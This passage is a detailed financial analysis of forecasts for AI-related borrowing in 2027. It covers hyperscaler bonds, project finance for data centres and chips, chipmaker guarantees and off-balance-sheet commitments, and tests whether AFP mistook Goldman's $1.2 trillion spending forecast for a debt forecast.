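The companies in the average also differ widely. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, when its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Its capex was $55.7 billion, so its debt share was 77%. Oracle would find it harder than the others to keep borrowing at that rate. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB-, one step above high yield, and the company plans to raise only about $40 billion in its next fiscal year, half of it from new shares. For the group's debt share to rise in 2027 while Oracle borrows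 less, the four stronger companies will have to borrow more.

### A trader's estimate of $340 billion

In September Jeffrey Papai, the Goldman bond trader, made his own estimate for 2027. He expected hyperscalers and chipmakers to sell about $340 billion of bonds, 40% more than in 2026, and he noted that this was a rough extrapolation and not an official Goldman forecast. 卜 reported his assumptions on Wallstreetcn:

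- Hyperscaler capex will be about $930 billion.
- The companies will finance 37.5% of it with debt, up from about 30% in 2026, because Papai expects them to sell fewer new shares.
- About 70% of that debt will be in US dollars, down from about 80%, as the companies sell more bonds in other currencies.
- Chipmakers will add $50 billion to $75 billion, up from about $35 billion.

These inputs do not produce $340 billion. Debt of 37.5% on $930 billion of capex is $349 billion, and the currency step reduces that to 70%, or $244 billion. Adding the chipmakers gives $294 billion to $319 billion, which is at least $21 billion too little. Without the currency step, the total is $399 billion to $424 billion, at least $59 billion too much.

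His growth rate fits better. With Hammond's $800 billion of capex for 2026, Papai's assumptions for that year give $227 billion, so the 2027 range is 30% to 41% higher. Papai may have rounded his inputs or included something in both years that he does not list, and either could explain such a small gap. If 75% of the debt were in dollars and chipmakers sold the full $75 billion, the total would be $337 billion.

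The $930 billion capex figure is harder to explain. Papai describes it as the midpoint of forecasts from Goldman's research division and Bloomberg. If Goldman's forecast was the $1.1 trillion that Hammond's team published in June, Bloomberg's would have to be $760 billion, which is less than Goldman expects the companies to spend in 2026. Papai was probably using an older forecast or a narrower group of companies.

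His $340 billion forecast is lower than Lynam's $400 billion to $420 billion because he starts with less capex and, apparently, counts only dollar bonds. He expects the companies to rely more on debt than she does. With capex of $1.2 trillion and his other assumptions unchanged, his forecast would be $365 billion to $390 billion in dollar bonds alone.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

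The table below applies Goldman's method to three levels of capex in 2027. The lowest is close to Papai's figure, the middle is Hammond's September forecast, and the highest is the upper scenario his team published in June.

Some combinations of capex and debt share are much less likely than others. If capex were only $0.9 trillion, operating cash flow of about $890 billion would pay for nearly all of it, and the companies would have little reason to borrow 40% of it. At $1.4 trillion, they would be about $510 billion short before paying any dividends, so borrowing only 30% of capex would require them to sell a very large amount of stock or draw heavily on savings. The likelier results run from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Even the largest of these is less than half of the $1.2 trillion that AFP reported.

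| Capex in 2027 | 30% from debt | 35% from debt | 40% from debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 trillion | $270 billion | $315 billion | $360 billion |
| $1.2 trillion | $360 billion | $420 billion | $480 billion |
| $1.4 trillion | $420 billion | $490 billion | $560 billion |

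## What AI borrowing comes on top of the hyperscalers' own bonds?

By late July 2026, Goldman had counted $489 billion of AI-related debt sold since January, and the hyperscalers had sold only about 40% of it. Other companies across the AI ecosystem, including data-centre builders, smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips, and chipmakers, raised about $295 billion. 中财网's *AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元* (2026) reported the $489 billion total, but its headline mistakenly attributed all of it to the technology giants. Twelve days later, Lynam, the credit strategist, rounded the total to nearly $500 billion on the podcast.

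Other Goldman figures give a rough idea of who the borrowers were. Goldman's credit strategists counted about $150 billion of project finance in 2026 by mid-November, and Jeffrey Papai, the bond trader, put chipmakers' bonds at about $35 billion for the year. Even if all of that had been raised by July, it would account for only $185 billion of the $295 billion. Smaller cloud companies, data-centre operators and other businesses that Goldman links to AI probably raised the remaining $110 billion or more through ordinary corporate bonds and loans.

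Much of this debt is high yield. Lynam said most AI deals in that market run for five years and are worth billions of dollars each, large enough to raise the average size of an American high-yield deal. TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner that now runs AI data centres, sold $3.2 billion of high-yield bonds with Google's backing, according to the Greek site bankingnews.gr. Companies have also used leveraged loans, which banks arrange for low-rated borrowers and sell to investors.

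Companies sold more than $74 billion of AI-related debt in April 2026, according to Morgan Stanley figures reposted by the Danish site ugebrev.dk. Project finance for data-centre buildings made up 85% of the high-yield debt and 40% of the investment-grade debt.

Some of the lending is private. 中财网 put private-market data-centre deals at nearly $200 billion since the start of 2025. Such deals are hard to count, and the Federal Reserve's measure of AI debt omits one class of private placement, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

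### How a data centre gets its own debt

In project finance, lenders rely on the income of a single project. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) described the usual arrangement for data centres in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Alder, the invented company from earlier, could use it to get a building with 10 megawatts of computing capacity, at a cost of $150 million before any chips go in:

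1. Alder and an infrastructure fund set up a separate company to own the building. They put in $30 million between them, of which Alder pays $6 million for a 20% stake.
2. Alder signs a 15-year lease at $17 million a year.
3. With that lease in hand, the project company borrows the other $120 million at 8% interest from private credit funds, insurers and similar lenders.
4. When the building opens, Alder starts paying rent. About $14 million a year goes to the lenders, which clears the debt over the 15 years, and the owners keep the remaining $3 million.

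Alder gets the use of a $150 million building for $6 million upfront. It will have to record a lease liability once the lease begins, but the project company owes the $120 million of debt. BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the tenant's obligations are economically close to debt.

The lenders' safety depends mostly on the tenant. If a hyperscaler with a high credit rating signs the lease or adds a guarantee, the project's debt can have investment-grade features too. A tenant can't easily get out of a 15-year lease, so the main risks are that it goes bankrupt or that the lease ends before the project company has repaid its debt.

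Suppose Alder fails after five years. The project company still owes about $94 million and has no rent. If the company finds a new tenant at $17 million a year, the lenders lose nothing. If the best offer is $12 million, the company can't make its payments of $14 million, and the owners must put in more money or negotiate with the lenders, who may take over the building. The owners lose their $30 million first. The lenders lose money if the building then sells for less than they are owed, and they usually have no claim on the infrastructure fund's other assets.

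Hyperscalers increasingly want shorter leases because AI hardware lasts only four to six years. According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), they reassure lenders with a residual-value guarantee, under which the tenant pays some or all of the shortfall if it leaves and the property is worth less than an agreed amount. Meta gave a $28 billion guarantee of this kind and recorded no liability for it.

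Investors have become warier of these deals. Ablon, of Goldman's credit sales desk, said in August that 17 of 23 data-centre joint-venture deals were trading at wider spreads than when they were sold, so their first buyers had paper losses. Some data-centre bonds with investment-grade ratings also paid significantly more than ordinary bonds rated BB, the top grade of high yield. Investors evidently didn't treat the rating on a leased data centre as equal to the same rating on an established company.

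### Borrowing against chips

Chip financing works in much the same way. A separate company borrows money to buy chips, rents them out and repays its lenders from the rent, as 东方财富网's *高盛上调2027年AI项目融资预期逾八成至5450亿美元 并提示融资成本走高* (2026) explains. But chips lose value much faster than buildings, so the lenders need their money back sooner.

Filling Alder's building with chips costs $250 million. If a project company borrows $200 million of that at 9% over five years, it must pay its lenders about $51 million a year, compared with $14 million for the building. After two years it still owes $130 million. If Alder stops paying at that point, the lenders have a claim on used chips that must compete with newer models. The lenders lose $30 million if the chips sell for $100 million, and $80 million if they sell for $50 million.

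Lenders are therefore reluctant to rely on chips as collateral, and when the customer's credit is weak they often want the chipmaker to guarantee the deal. The chipmaker may guarantee a minimum value for the used chips or promise to cover missed payments. Suppose Alder's chipmaker agrees to cover losses of up to 25% of the original loan, or $50 million. If the chips sell for $100 million, the guarantee covers the entire loss. If they sell for $50 million, the lenders still lose $30 million.

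Some guarantees are much larger. In May 2026, the chipmaker Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion (86%) of a $35 billion chip financing for Anthropic. A guarantee of that proportion on Alder's chips would cover the lenders even if the chips were worthless after two years.

A chipmaker gives these guarantees because they help it sell chips. But they are most likely to cost it money in a downturn, when customers default, used chips lose value and new chips are hard to sell. Goldman's credit strategists warned that the guarantees often last for years after the chipmaker records the revenue from the sale. The guarantees don't currently appear as debt on the chipmaker's balance sheet, although rating agencies have noticed the risk building up across deals.

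### From $300 billion to $545 billion

In August Lynam expected $300 billion of project finance and data-centre deals in 2027, on top of the hyperscalers' own bonds. The forecast was still $300 billion in October, when 华尔街见闻's *高盛：AI不缺钱，私募市场还有4.5万亿美元弹药* listed it separately from $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds. On 17 November Goldman's credit strategists raised it by 82%, to $545 billion.

| Project finance worldwide | 2026 to mid-November | Forecast for 2027 | Multiple |
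|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | $102 billion | $225 billion | 2.2 |
| Chips | $48 billion | $320 billion | 6.7 |
| Total | $150 billion | $545 billion | 3.6 |

The strategists started from the data-centre capacity that companies plan to build, according to an AI-generated summary on Sina Finance. They assumed that each megawatt costs $15 million for the building and its power connection, and $25 million for the chips. They also assumed that project finance would cover 45% to 50% of the cost of buildings, and 30% of the cost of chips in hyperscalers' projects or 45% in other companies' projects.

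These numbers come from a machine-written account of a client note and need checking, but they are consistent with one another. Borrowing of $225 billion at those percentages implies $450 billion to $500 billion of buildings, or 30 to 33 gigawatts of capacity. Chips for that capacity would cost about $750 billion to $830 billion. The $320 billion forecast is 38% to 43% of that, between the two assumed shares. The combined cost of buildings and chips, $40 billion a gigawatt, is also close to the $42 billion that Eric Sheridan's team at Goldman used in its own calculation.

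The forecast for buildings looks fairly safe. It requires lenders to lend a little more than twice what they lent in most of 2026, when lending was far higher than expected. According to the Sina Finance summary, Goldman began that year forecasting only $76 billion of project finance. Companies already pay for a good part of their buildings with project finance, so most of the growth can come from more construction.

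The chip forecast depends much more on companies financing a larger share of their purchases. The Goldman Sachs Global Institute estimated that companies would spend $494 billion on AI computing equipment in 2026, so the $48 billion of chip financing by mid-November covered only about a tenth of that. For 2027, Goldman's strategists assume that financing will cover around 40% of this spending.

Goldman expects more AI spending to go through project companies and similar structures, which pay lenders a higher spread, because the bond market is becoming harder to use. By early November the hyperscalers had sold more bonds than Goldman had forecast for the whole year, and investors who held a lot of them wanted higher returns to buy more. Investors were also pickier about lower-rated companies.

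Construction delays could push some of the borrowing into 2028, because lenders have little reason to finance chips for a building that has no power yet. A forecast based on planned capacity assumes that it will be ready roughly on time.

### Will chipmakers give the guarantees?

In August 2026 Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, announced a $500 billion platform to finance purchases of its chips. Campbell reported in *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch* that the platform's partners include Blackstone, Apollo and Goldman Sachs. Nvidia offered to guarantee up to 25% of each deal. Three months later, the platform had not completed any deals, according to 东方财富网. Lenders wanted a larger guarantee and pointed to Broadcom's deal with Anthropic.

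Nvidia's management then became more cautious about guarantees. On 17 November, the day of Goldman's new forecast, interim chief executive Colette Kress told investors that the company would rigorously assess future ones. She said Nvidia would still help some very strong customers with financing. But lenders most need a guarantee when the customer is weaker.

Weaker customers matter a great deal to the forecast. If the assumptions on Sina Finance are right, projects outside the hyperscalers would account for about $210 billion to $285 billion of the $320 billion in chip debt. Guaranteeing a quarter of these projects' debt would require $53 billion to $71 billion in guarantees, and guaranteeing the same proportion as Broadcom would require at least $180 billion. Some of these customers will be strong enough to borrow without a guarantee, so the amount needed should be lower.

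Kress put Nvidia's existing guarantees at about $118 billion, but most of that seems to be for one site. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found that Nvidia had guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus owned by the developer SB Energy. Nvidia pays if a tenant there becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect as the leases begin and shrinks over 20 years, so it looks more like support for data-centre leases than for short-term chip loans. If Kress's total includes all $105 billion, Nvidia has guaranteed about $13 billion elsewhere.

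Goldman acknowledged in its November note that tighter terms had already slowed project financing that quarter and left a backlog of unfinished deals. If lenders and chipmakers settle their differences, the backlog will add to borrowing in 2027. Financing for buildings faces a milder problem, which is that higher interest rates mean tenants must pay more rent. If they refuse, the project has to borrow less and its owners have to put in more of their own money.

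Goldman also has a business interest in this market. It was already looking for investors to join the Nvidia platform in August, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Mobilizes Investors for Nvidia’s $500 Billion AI Infrastructure Push* (2026). The bank stands to benefit if investors come to see chip financing as a large and normal market. That doesn't make its research wrong, and its strategists did tell investors to be patient and selective with data-centre debt.

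The $320 billion for chips is the least certain part of Goldman's forecast. If chip financing only tripled from its 2026 level and financing for buildings grew as expected, project finance would total about $370 billion.

### Commitments that don't appear as debt

An off-balance-sheet commitment is a payment that a company has promised to make but doesn't yet record as debt. The largest are leases on data centres that aren't ready and orders for equipment that hasn't arrived. Guarantees also count, although the company pays only if something goes wrong.

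The five largest American hyperscalers had $969 billion of future data-centre lease payments at the end of 2025, according to figures from the rating agency Moody's reported by Shaping Tomorrow. Of this, $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun, so it did not appear on the companies' balance sheets. Those leases came to 13% more than the companies' total debt, as Moody's measures it.

In November 2026, the Federal Reserve published a larger figure of more than $3 trillion for off-balance-sheet AI commitments at seven companies, according to Lichtenberg's *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). These commitments had grown faster than the companies' debt, and included over $1 trillion in leases yet to begin and over $2 trillion in contracts and guarantees. The recorded debt of seven technology companies was a little over $800 billion in mid-2026,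 according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

The $3 trillion is less alarming than it sounds. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, described it as a "potential maximum nominal value", which means that it counts every guarantee in full and doesn't discount future payments. Alder's rent, for example, comes to $255 million over fifteen years at $17 million a year, but at 8% interest those payments are worth only about $146 million today. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the $3 trillion from company filings and found that it was mostly the companies' own leases and orders, with only about 4% in guarantees for other companies.

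Goldman estimated in November that $685 billion of off-balance-sheet commitments falls due by the end of 2027. Only secondhand reports of the estimate are public, so it isn't clear exactly which companies and contracts it covers. If they are roughly the same as those in the Federal Reserve's $3 trillion total, more than three-quarters of that total falls due after 2027. The companies can pay much of the $685 billion from their operating cash flow, so they need not borrow the full amount.

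### Counting the same data centre twice

Adding these commitments to debt issuance can count the same data centre twice. Alder has promised to pay $255 million in rent, and the project company has borrowed $120 million. Together that makes $375 million for a building that cost $150 million. But the project company uses Alder's rent to repay its lenders, so much of the same money appears in both figures. According to EconoTimes, the Bank of England has said that long-term commitments from large companies provide the expected income that helps financing vehicles borrow.

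Equipment orders cause the same problem. Suppose Alder buys its $250 million of chips itself. The order is an off-balance-sheet commitment until the chips arrive, when it becomes capital expenditure. If Alder sells bonds to pay for them, the bonds count as issuance. Adding the order to the bonds would give $500 million for $250 million of chips. Adding guarantees to debt would cause a larger error, because Broadcom's $30 billion guarantee covers debt that the $35 billion Anthropic deal already includes.

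Refinancing can inflate a total even if it includes only debt. Lynam said her colleague Arun Manohar expects asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of assets such as leases, to play a larger role once data centres are finished. If a project company sells these bonds to repay its construction loan, gross issuance includes both the bonds and the loan, although the company may owe the same amount as before.

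Hyperscaler bonds and project finance can mostly be added together, because different companies owe the money. Lynam described the $300 billion as "above and beyond" what hyperscalers would issue directly. Adding the $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds gave a total of $720 billion for 2027. The November increase takes the total to $965 billion, assuming Goldman hasn't changed its bond forecast.

Some overlap may remain even there. The hyperscalers' capex guidance partly includes finance leases, and some of the leased servers may belong to project companies that borrowed to buy them. If Goldman's capex forecast includes those servers, applying its 35% debt share would make the bond forecast somewhat too high, because the project companies have already financed that equipment.

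## Is the $1.2 trillion a figure for borrowing or for spending?

AFP probably took Goldman's forecast of what five companies will spend and reported it as a forecast of what the technology sector will borrow. No Goldman document from September or early October 2026 that forecasts $1.2 trillion of AI debt has appeared in the English, Chinese or French press.

A Goldman forecast of $1.2 trillion in AI borrowing may still exist, because the bank sends many of its notes only to clients. But its AI forecasts tend to leak. Chinese news sites reported even the $340 billion bond estimate that Jeffrey Papai, the bond trader, called a rough extrapolation. The $1.2 trillion forecast would have been much bigger news, yet AFP seems to be the only outlet that reported one.

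AFP's number may instead be a real Goldman estimate of all AI-related debt, including project finance and borrowing by chipmakers and smaller data-centre companies. Goldman's published forecasts for 2027 are close enough to that total to make this worth testing.

| Date (2026) | Who at Goldman | Forecast for 2027 | What it covers | Debt or spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on March data | Global Institute | $1.01 trillion | AI computing equipment, data centres and power | Spending |
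| June | Hammond's equity strategists | $1.1 trillion | Capex of five hyperscalers | Spending |
| July | Credit strategists | about $400 billion | Investment-grade bonds of the same five | Debt |
| August | Lynam, credit strategist | $300 billion | Project finance and data-centre deals | Debt |
| September | Papai, bond trader | $340 billion | Bonds of hyperscalers and chipmakers | Debt |
| Late September | Hammond's equity strategists | $1.2 trillion | Capex of five hyperscalers | Spending |
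| Mid-October | Papai, bond trader | $275 billion | AI-related investment-grade bonds of up to seven years | Debt |
| October | Author not named | $420 billion, later $440 billion | Hyperscaler bonds | Debt |
| 17 November | Credit strategists | $545 billion | Project finance for buildings and chips | Debt |
| November | Economists | $1.8 trillion | AI investment by all companies worldwide | Spending |
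| 18 November | Annual credit outlook | $2.4 trillion | All US investment-grade bonds, AI or not | Debt |

Every AI forecast of $1 trillion or more in the table measures spending. The largest AI debt forecast is $545 billion.

The debt rows overlap, so they can't be added up. For instance, Papai's $275 billion, from 鉅亨網's *高盛示警：AI債券發行空窗期即將結束！1500億美元融資潮恐衝擊信用債市* (2026), presumably includes short-dated hyperscaler bonds that are also in the $420 billion.

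The last row gives a sense of scale. According to 金融界's *高盛预计2027年全球信用债供应创新高 美国投资级发行2.4万亿美元* (2026), Goldman expects record bond sales in 2027 because of AI financing. AI borrowing of $1.2 trillion would equal half of the $2.4 trillion it forecasts for US investment-grade issuance that year. That seems high, but size alone doesn't rule out a borrowing figure, because a lot of AI debt is high yield, private or in other currencies.

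### How a spending forecast could turn into a borrowing forecast

Hammond's note and AFP's story give the same number, and reports of the note appeared eleven days before the story. The note also pointed to a greater need for borrowing and new shares, according to the Dubai newspaper البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026). A journalist writing about AI borrowing therefore had good reason to use the note, whose main figure for 2027 was $1.2 trillion of spending.

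The mistake could also have come from Goldman Sachs's August podcast. In it, Amanda Lynam said debt would pay for 35% of hyperscalers' capex in 2027, but she didn't give a dollar amount. To get one, a listener had to look up the capex forecast of $1.2 trillion and take 35% of it, which is $420 billion. A journalist who looked up the forecast but forgot to take 35% would have ended up with AFP's sentence.

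This is guesswork, but AFP may well have used the podcast, since its figures for both 2024 and 2026 fit the ones given there.

Mistakes like this are common. An AI-generated summary at the top of AFP's story in The Straits Times changed the period for the $500 billion in borrowing from nine months to "since 2024", and the page's description for search engines says the companies borrowed it "in 2024".

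Goldman's known borrowing forecasts are the best evidence that AFP made a mistake. When the story came out, Goldman was forecasting $400 billion to $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds and $300 billion of project finance, at most $720 billion in total. Two weeks later, 华尔街见闻 was still reporting the same view. If Goldman had already forecast $1.2 trillion of AI debt, it must have expected at least another $480 billion from borrowers that neither figure covers.

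### Could Goldman have meant all AI debt?

Lynam's team counted $489 billion of AI-related debt by late July, with about 40% of it from hyperscalers. If the hyperscalers keep that share in 2027, their bonds imply a total for the whole industry:

- $400 billion of hyperscaler bonds implies $1.0 trillion of AI debt.
- $420 billion implies $1.05 trillion.
- $440 billion, Goldman's later forecast, implies $1.1 trillion.

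To reach $1.2 trillion this way, hyperscalers would have to sell $480 billion of bonds, or 40% of their expected capex. Goldman forecasts 35%, or $420 billion. That would still fit a total of $1.2 trillion if the hyperscalers' share of the total were slightly lower, at 35% instead of 40%.

But the hyperscalers' 40% share may not hold. It comes from seven months in which chip financing was small, and Goldman now expects chip financing to grow much faster than hyperscaler bonds. If that happens, the hyperscalers' share would fall, and dividing by 40% would underestimate the total.

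Adding up the parts avoids this problem. In early October they came to $720 billion, which was $480 billion short of the $1.2 trillion. The remaining borrowers are chipmakers, smaller cloud companies and data-centre operators that use ordinary bonds or loans. Goldman's figures suggest they raised at least $145 billion by late July (the $295 billion raised by everyone except hyperscalers, minus the $150 billion of project finance that Goldman had counted by mid-November). At that pace they would raise about $260 billion a year, so they would have to borrow nearly twice as much in 2027 to supply the remaining $480 billion.

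By the second half of November, Goldman had raised its project-finance forecast to $545 billion. Adding $440 billion of hyperscaler bonds brought the total to $985 billion. Other borrowers would need to raise $215 billion to bring it to $1.2 trillion, a slower pace than in early 2026. So even if AFP made a mistake in October, its number was close to what Goldman's forecasts implied six weeks later.

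That doesn't mean AFP was right all along. In October, Goldman could have forecast a total of $1.2 trillion in borrowing only if it expected a large amount that it hadn't yet included in its project-finance forecast. In September Papai thought that chip financing might exceed $100 billion and be the biggest source of growth, but 卜 reported him as saying he couldn't give a specific estimate because the deals were opaque and their timing was hard to predict. Goldman's research team could have made an estimate even though its trader didn't, but there is no sign that it did so before November.

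The $985 billion may also be somewhat too high as a measure of new money for AI, because refinanced construction loans and leased servers can be counted twice.

Another detail in AFP's story suggests that the agency had research on debt. It reported that the AI sector would borrow more in 2026, after inflation, than American cable operators borrowed to build out the internet or railway companies borrowed in the nineteenth century. Hammond's note also mentioned the railways, but it compared investment as a share of GDP, so AFP's comparison of borrowing must come from somewhere else. AFP gives no source for it. If it came from a Goldman credit note, that note could also have contained a debt forecast for 2027.

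A later estimate from another part of Goldman is weak evidence against a $1.2 trillion debt forecast. In December, Goldman Sachs Asset Management wrote that AI-related debt issuance could exceed $600 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026). It isn't clear whether that figure is for 2026 or 2027. If it is for 2027, Goldman's asset managers expect about half as much borrowing as AFP reported. If it is for 2026, it is in line with other counts for that year and isn't evidence for or against the forecast.

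Sums that happen to give $1.2 trillion are easy to find. Goldman's July tally of $489 billion plus the $720 billion it expected for 2027 makes $1.21 trillion, which would be borrowing over two years. Goldman's credit outlook forecasts $1.15 trillion of net US investment-grade supply (new bonds minus repayments) in 2027, which rounds to $1.2 trillion, but that forecast covers every industry and came out six weeks after AFP's story. With so many forecasts around, a near match produced by adding or scaling is weak evidence. Hammond's forecast matches without any arithmetic because his team published it as $1.2 trillion.

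### Where AFP's $500 billion came from

AFP compared the forecast with the $500 billion. If that figure is Goldman's tally of all AI debt, a reader would expect the $1.2 trillion to cover all AI debt as well.

The $500 billion figure is probably Goldman's tally. That tally stood at $489 billion on 22 July, when 中财网 noted that the year had five months left. The Global Treasurer still used the figure on 18 August, in the headline *What the $489B AI Debt Wave Means for Treasury Risk* (2026). By October, a journalist could easily have rounded it to $500 billion and assumed that it was up to date.

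If $500 billion were the correct total on Goldman's definition at the end of September, the whole AI industry would have borrowed only about $11 billion in the preceding ten weeks. It had been borrowing about $73 billion a month, a pace that would have brought the total to about $660 billion.

Borrowing slowed sharply. Papai found that no AI company had sold a bond of more than $3 billion in September or the first half of October, according to 鉅亨網. But his finding doesn't cover August or smaller deals. Hyperscalers' borrowing had also passed Goldman's full-year forecast of $250 billion by early November, up at least $56 billion since July. Microsoft's sale on 29 October accounts for only $25 billion of that increase, and some of the rest probably came in August. The true nine-month total was therefore probably above $520 billion, which fits AFP's figure only if "around" is read a little loosely.

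AFP might instead have used a newer count by someone else. On 28 November, EconoTimes reported a market estimate of $599 billion for AI-related debt issuance in 2026. If that total covers January to late November and the borrowing was spread evenly, the total at the end of September would have been a little under $500 billion. EconoTimes doesn't name the forecaster or say what period the estimate covers, so this explanation is hard to check.

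AFP almost certainly didn't use the Federal Reserve's measure, which had passed $680 billion by October. That measure also showed $130 billion of debt in 2023, so a journalist who had seen it would be unlikely to have written that the sector borrowed "next to nothing" a year later.

If the $500 billion comes from Goldman's July tally, it counts debt across the whole industry, whereas the $1.2 trillion forecast that AFP reported directly after it probably counts spending by five companies. The apparent jump between the two figures would then not show how much borrowing is expected to grow.

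### Which figures are safe to quote

The odds are perhaps three or four to one that AFP misreported Goldman's spending forecast as a borrowing forecast. AFP's figure exactly matches Hammond's, the two reports appeared close together, and Goldman's borrowing forecasts are much lower. But AFP's Spanish text in La Nación refers explicitly to debt issuance, and a total for all AI debt could plausibly reach $1.2 trillion. A dated Goldman note giving that total for AI debt would confirm AFP's report.

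As of late September 2026, Goldman expected five hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027. The closest equivalent for borrowing at the time of AFP's story was $420 billion of hyperscaler bonds plus $300 billion of project finance. A writer who uses the more recent figures, $440 billion plus $545 billion, should make clear that Goldman published the parts and someone else added them up.

If the $1.2 trillion is quoted as borrowing, it is best attributed to AFP's account of Goldman's view, not to Goldman directly. The $500 billion is safest quoted in its original form, which is that Goldman had counted $489 billion of AI-related debt worldwide by late July 2026.

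## Can lenders absorb the borrowing that Goldman expects?

Goldman's credit strategists think lenders will supply the money, but they don't expect buyers of US investment-grade bonds to supply all of it. Amanda Lynam, who leads the team, estimated on Goldman Sachs's August podcast that the hyperscalers could take on about $2 trillion of extra debt and keep investment-grade ratings, but that the US investment-grade market had room for only about $510 billion of it. The rest would have to come from other lenders, probably at a higher price.

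### How much the hyperscalers could owe

The $2 trillion comes from a calculation of leverage. Gross leverage is a company's total debt divided by its annual profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). Net leverage is the same ratio after subtracting the company's cash from its debt.

Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, has EBITDA of $150 million, debt of $140 million and $40 million in cash. Its gross leverage is 0.93 and its net leverage is 0.67. If it borrowed another $200 million and spent it, its net leverage would rise to 2, assuming EBITDA stayed the same.

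Lynam calculated how much the hyperscalers could borrow before reaching two times net leverage, or three times gross, which she considers reasonable for an investment-grade company. Her result seems to rely on rising profits. The five companies owed perhaps $800 billion in mid-2026, so if another $2 trillion takes them to three times gross leverage, their EBITDA must be about $930 billion. They will bring in only about $725 billion from operations in 2026.

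Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks the technology companies' creditworthiness depends on their operating cash flow rising from $600 billion a year to $2 trillion. If that doesn't happen, he expects spreads to widen and capital spending plans to stop, according to a Financial Times article that البيان published in Arabic. Goldman's earlier estimate of the companies' debt capacity was much lower. In November 2025, Ryan Hammond's equity team put it at $700 billion for the group without Oracle, Fortune reported.

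The answer also depends on what counts as debt. According to Morgan Stanley figures that 赵 cited in July, hyperscaler leverage doubled from 0.9 in the third quarter of 2025 to 1.8, rising by about 0.3 a quarter. At that pace it would reach 3 around the middle of 2027. FactSet's figures are lower, with four of the five companies at about 1 or less, which suggests that Morgan Stanley includes other obligations, probably leases.

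S&P also counts debt-like obligations when it assesses hyperscalers, according to The DESK's *Ratings & Analysis*. Lynam's team estimated in November that the five had $1.7 trillion of lease commitments, more than three-quarters of it for leases that hadn't begun. If rating agencies treated half of the $1.7 trillion as debt, the $2 trillion would shrink by over 40%.

In late October S&P lowered its rating outlook for Meta and the chipmaker Broadcom, partly because of such obligations, 华尔街见闻 reported. Goldman thinks AI companies' ratings could fall several grades without the companies losing access to the bond market, and compares them with drug companies, whose ratings slipped gradually a decade ago.

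### How much investors would hold

Lynam thinks the borrowing is limited more by investors' willingness to hold the bonds than by the companies' ability to repay them. Shareholders can make many times their money if AI succeeds, but bondholders get interest and repayment at best, so they worry more about having too much money with one borrower. Some high-yield indices cap each company at 2% or 3%. Investment-grade indices generally don't, but Ablon, Goldman's head of credit sales, said his clients have their own limits.

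To estimate a practical ceiling, Lynam looked at the three largest borrowers in the US investment-grade market, all of them banks. None has more than $175 billion of bonds in the Bloomberg index, or 2.3% of the total. If each of the five hyperscalers had as much debt in the index as these banks, together they would add $510 billion.

A rough check gives a similar answer. If $175 billion is 2.3% of the index, the index is worth about $7.6 trillion. The five hyperscalers made up 4% of it in July, or about $300 billion. Five borrowers at $175 billion each would owe $875 billion, which leaves room for about $570 billion more. Goldman may have got a lower number by using the average of the three banks instead of the largest.

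The $510 billion of room could last into 2028. The hyperscalers sold about $100 billion of bonds worldwide between Lynam's August count and early November. If 80% of that was in dollars, they had about $430 billion left. Goldman expects them to sell $440 billion in 2027, and Jeffrey Papai, the Goldman bond trader, assumes that 70% of their borrowing that year will be in dollars. That would use another $308 billion and leave about $120 billion, enough for about five months at the same pace.

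Lynam likewise saw "a pretty meaningful runway in 2026 and well into 2027". In October 华尔街见闻 reported that Goldman thought funding would stay fairly available through 2027 and 2028. But chipmakers and data-centre projects also sell investment-grade bonds, often to the same investors, so the hyperscalers will have to share that lending capacity.

### Why the comparison with banks may be generous

Some of Lynam's clients told her that $510 billion was too high. They own much more in technology shares than in bank shares, so a bad year for AI would hurt their shares and bonds together. Large institutions add up their exposure across shares and bonds.

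They also object to how many long-dated bonds the hyperscalers sell. **Duration** measures how strongly a bond's price reacts to a change in yields, and it is higher for long-dated bonds. If yields rise from 6.5% to 7.5%, a 30-year bond loses roughly 12% of its value and a five-year bond about 4%. An investor who limits risk by duration can therefore hold only about a third as much of the 30-year bond as of the five-year bond.

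Measured by duration, Amazon was already the largest company in the investment-grade index by August, up from 20th a year earlier, and Alphabet had climbed from 86th to 18th. An investor who applies the bank comparison to duration would conclude that Amazon has no room left.

Hyperscalers and chipmakers also have only about $45 billion of bonds maturing in 2027 and 2028, compared with at least $180 billion for banks, according to Papai's figures. When a bank repays a bond, investors can use the cash to buy its next one. With less debt coming due, hyperscalers have to persuade investors to put in new money or sell other investments.

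### What share of new bonds comes from AI?

Ablon calculated that AI accounted for 1% of new US investment-grade bonds in 2024, 7% in 2025 and 18% in 2026 up to August. AI's share of bonds lasting 15 years or more was 40%. Before the boom, clients waited for companies to sell 30-year bonds because there were so few.

In The Straits Times's version of AFP's story, Chris Della Fave of Post Oak Group, which advises on fund-raising, estimates that AI's share of corporate bond sales has risen from 4% to 25% in two years. AFP doesn't explain how he made this estimate. Including high-yield bonds wouldn't raise Ablon's 18% to 25%, because Ablon found about the same share among them.

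Della Fave probably uses a broader definition of AI than Ablon, perhaps including companies such as electricity suppliers or data-centre landlords, since his figure for 2024 is already four times Ablon's. He may also be measuring net issuance. Eufinger and Sakasai (2026), writing for the business school IESE, reported that AI made up about 30% of net new investment-grade supply in dollars.

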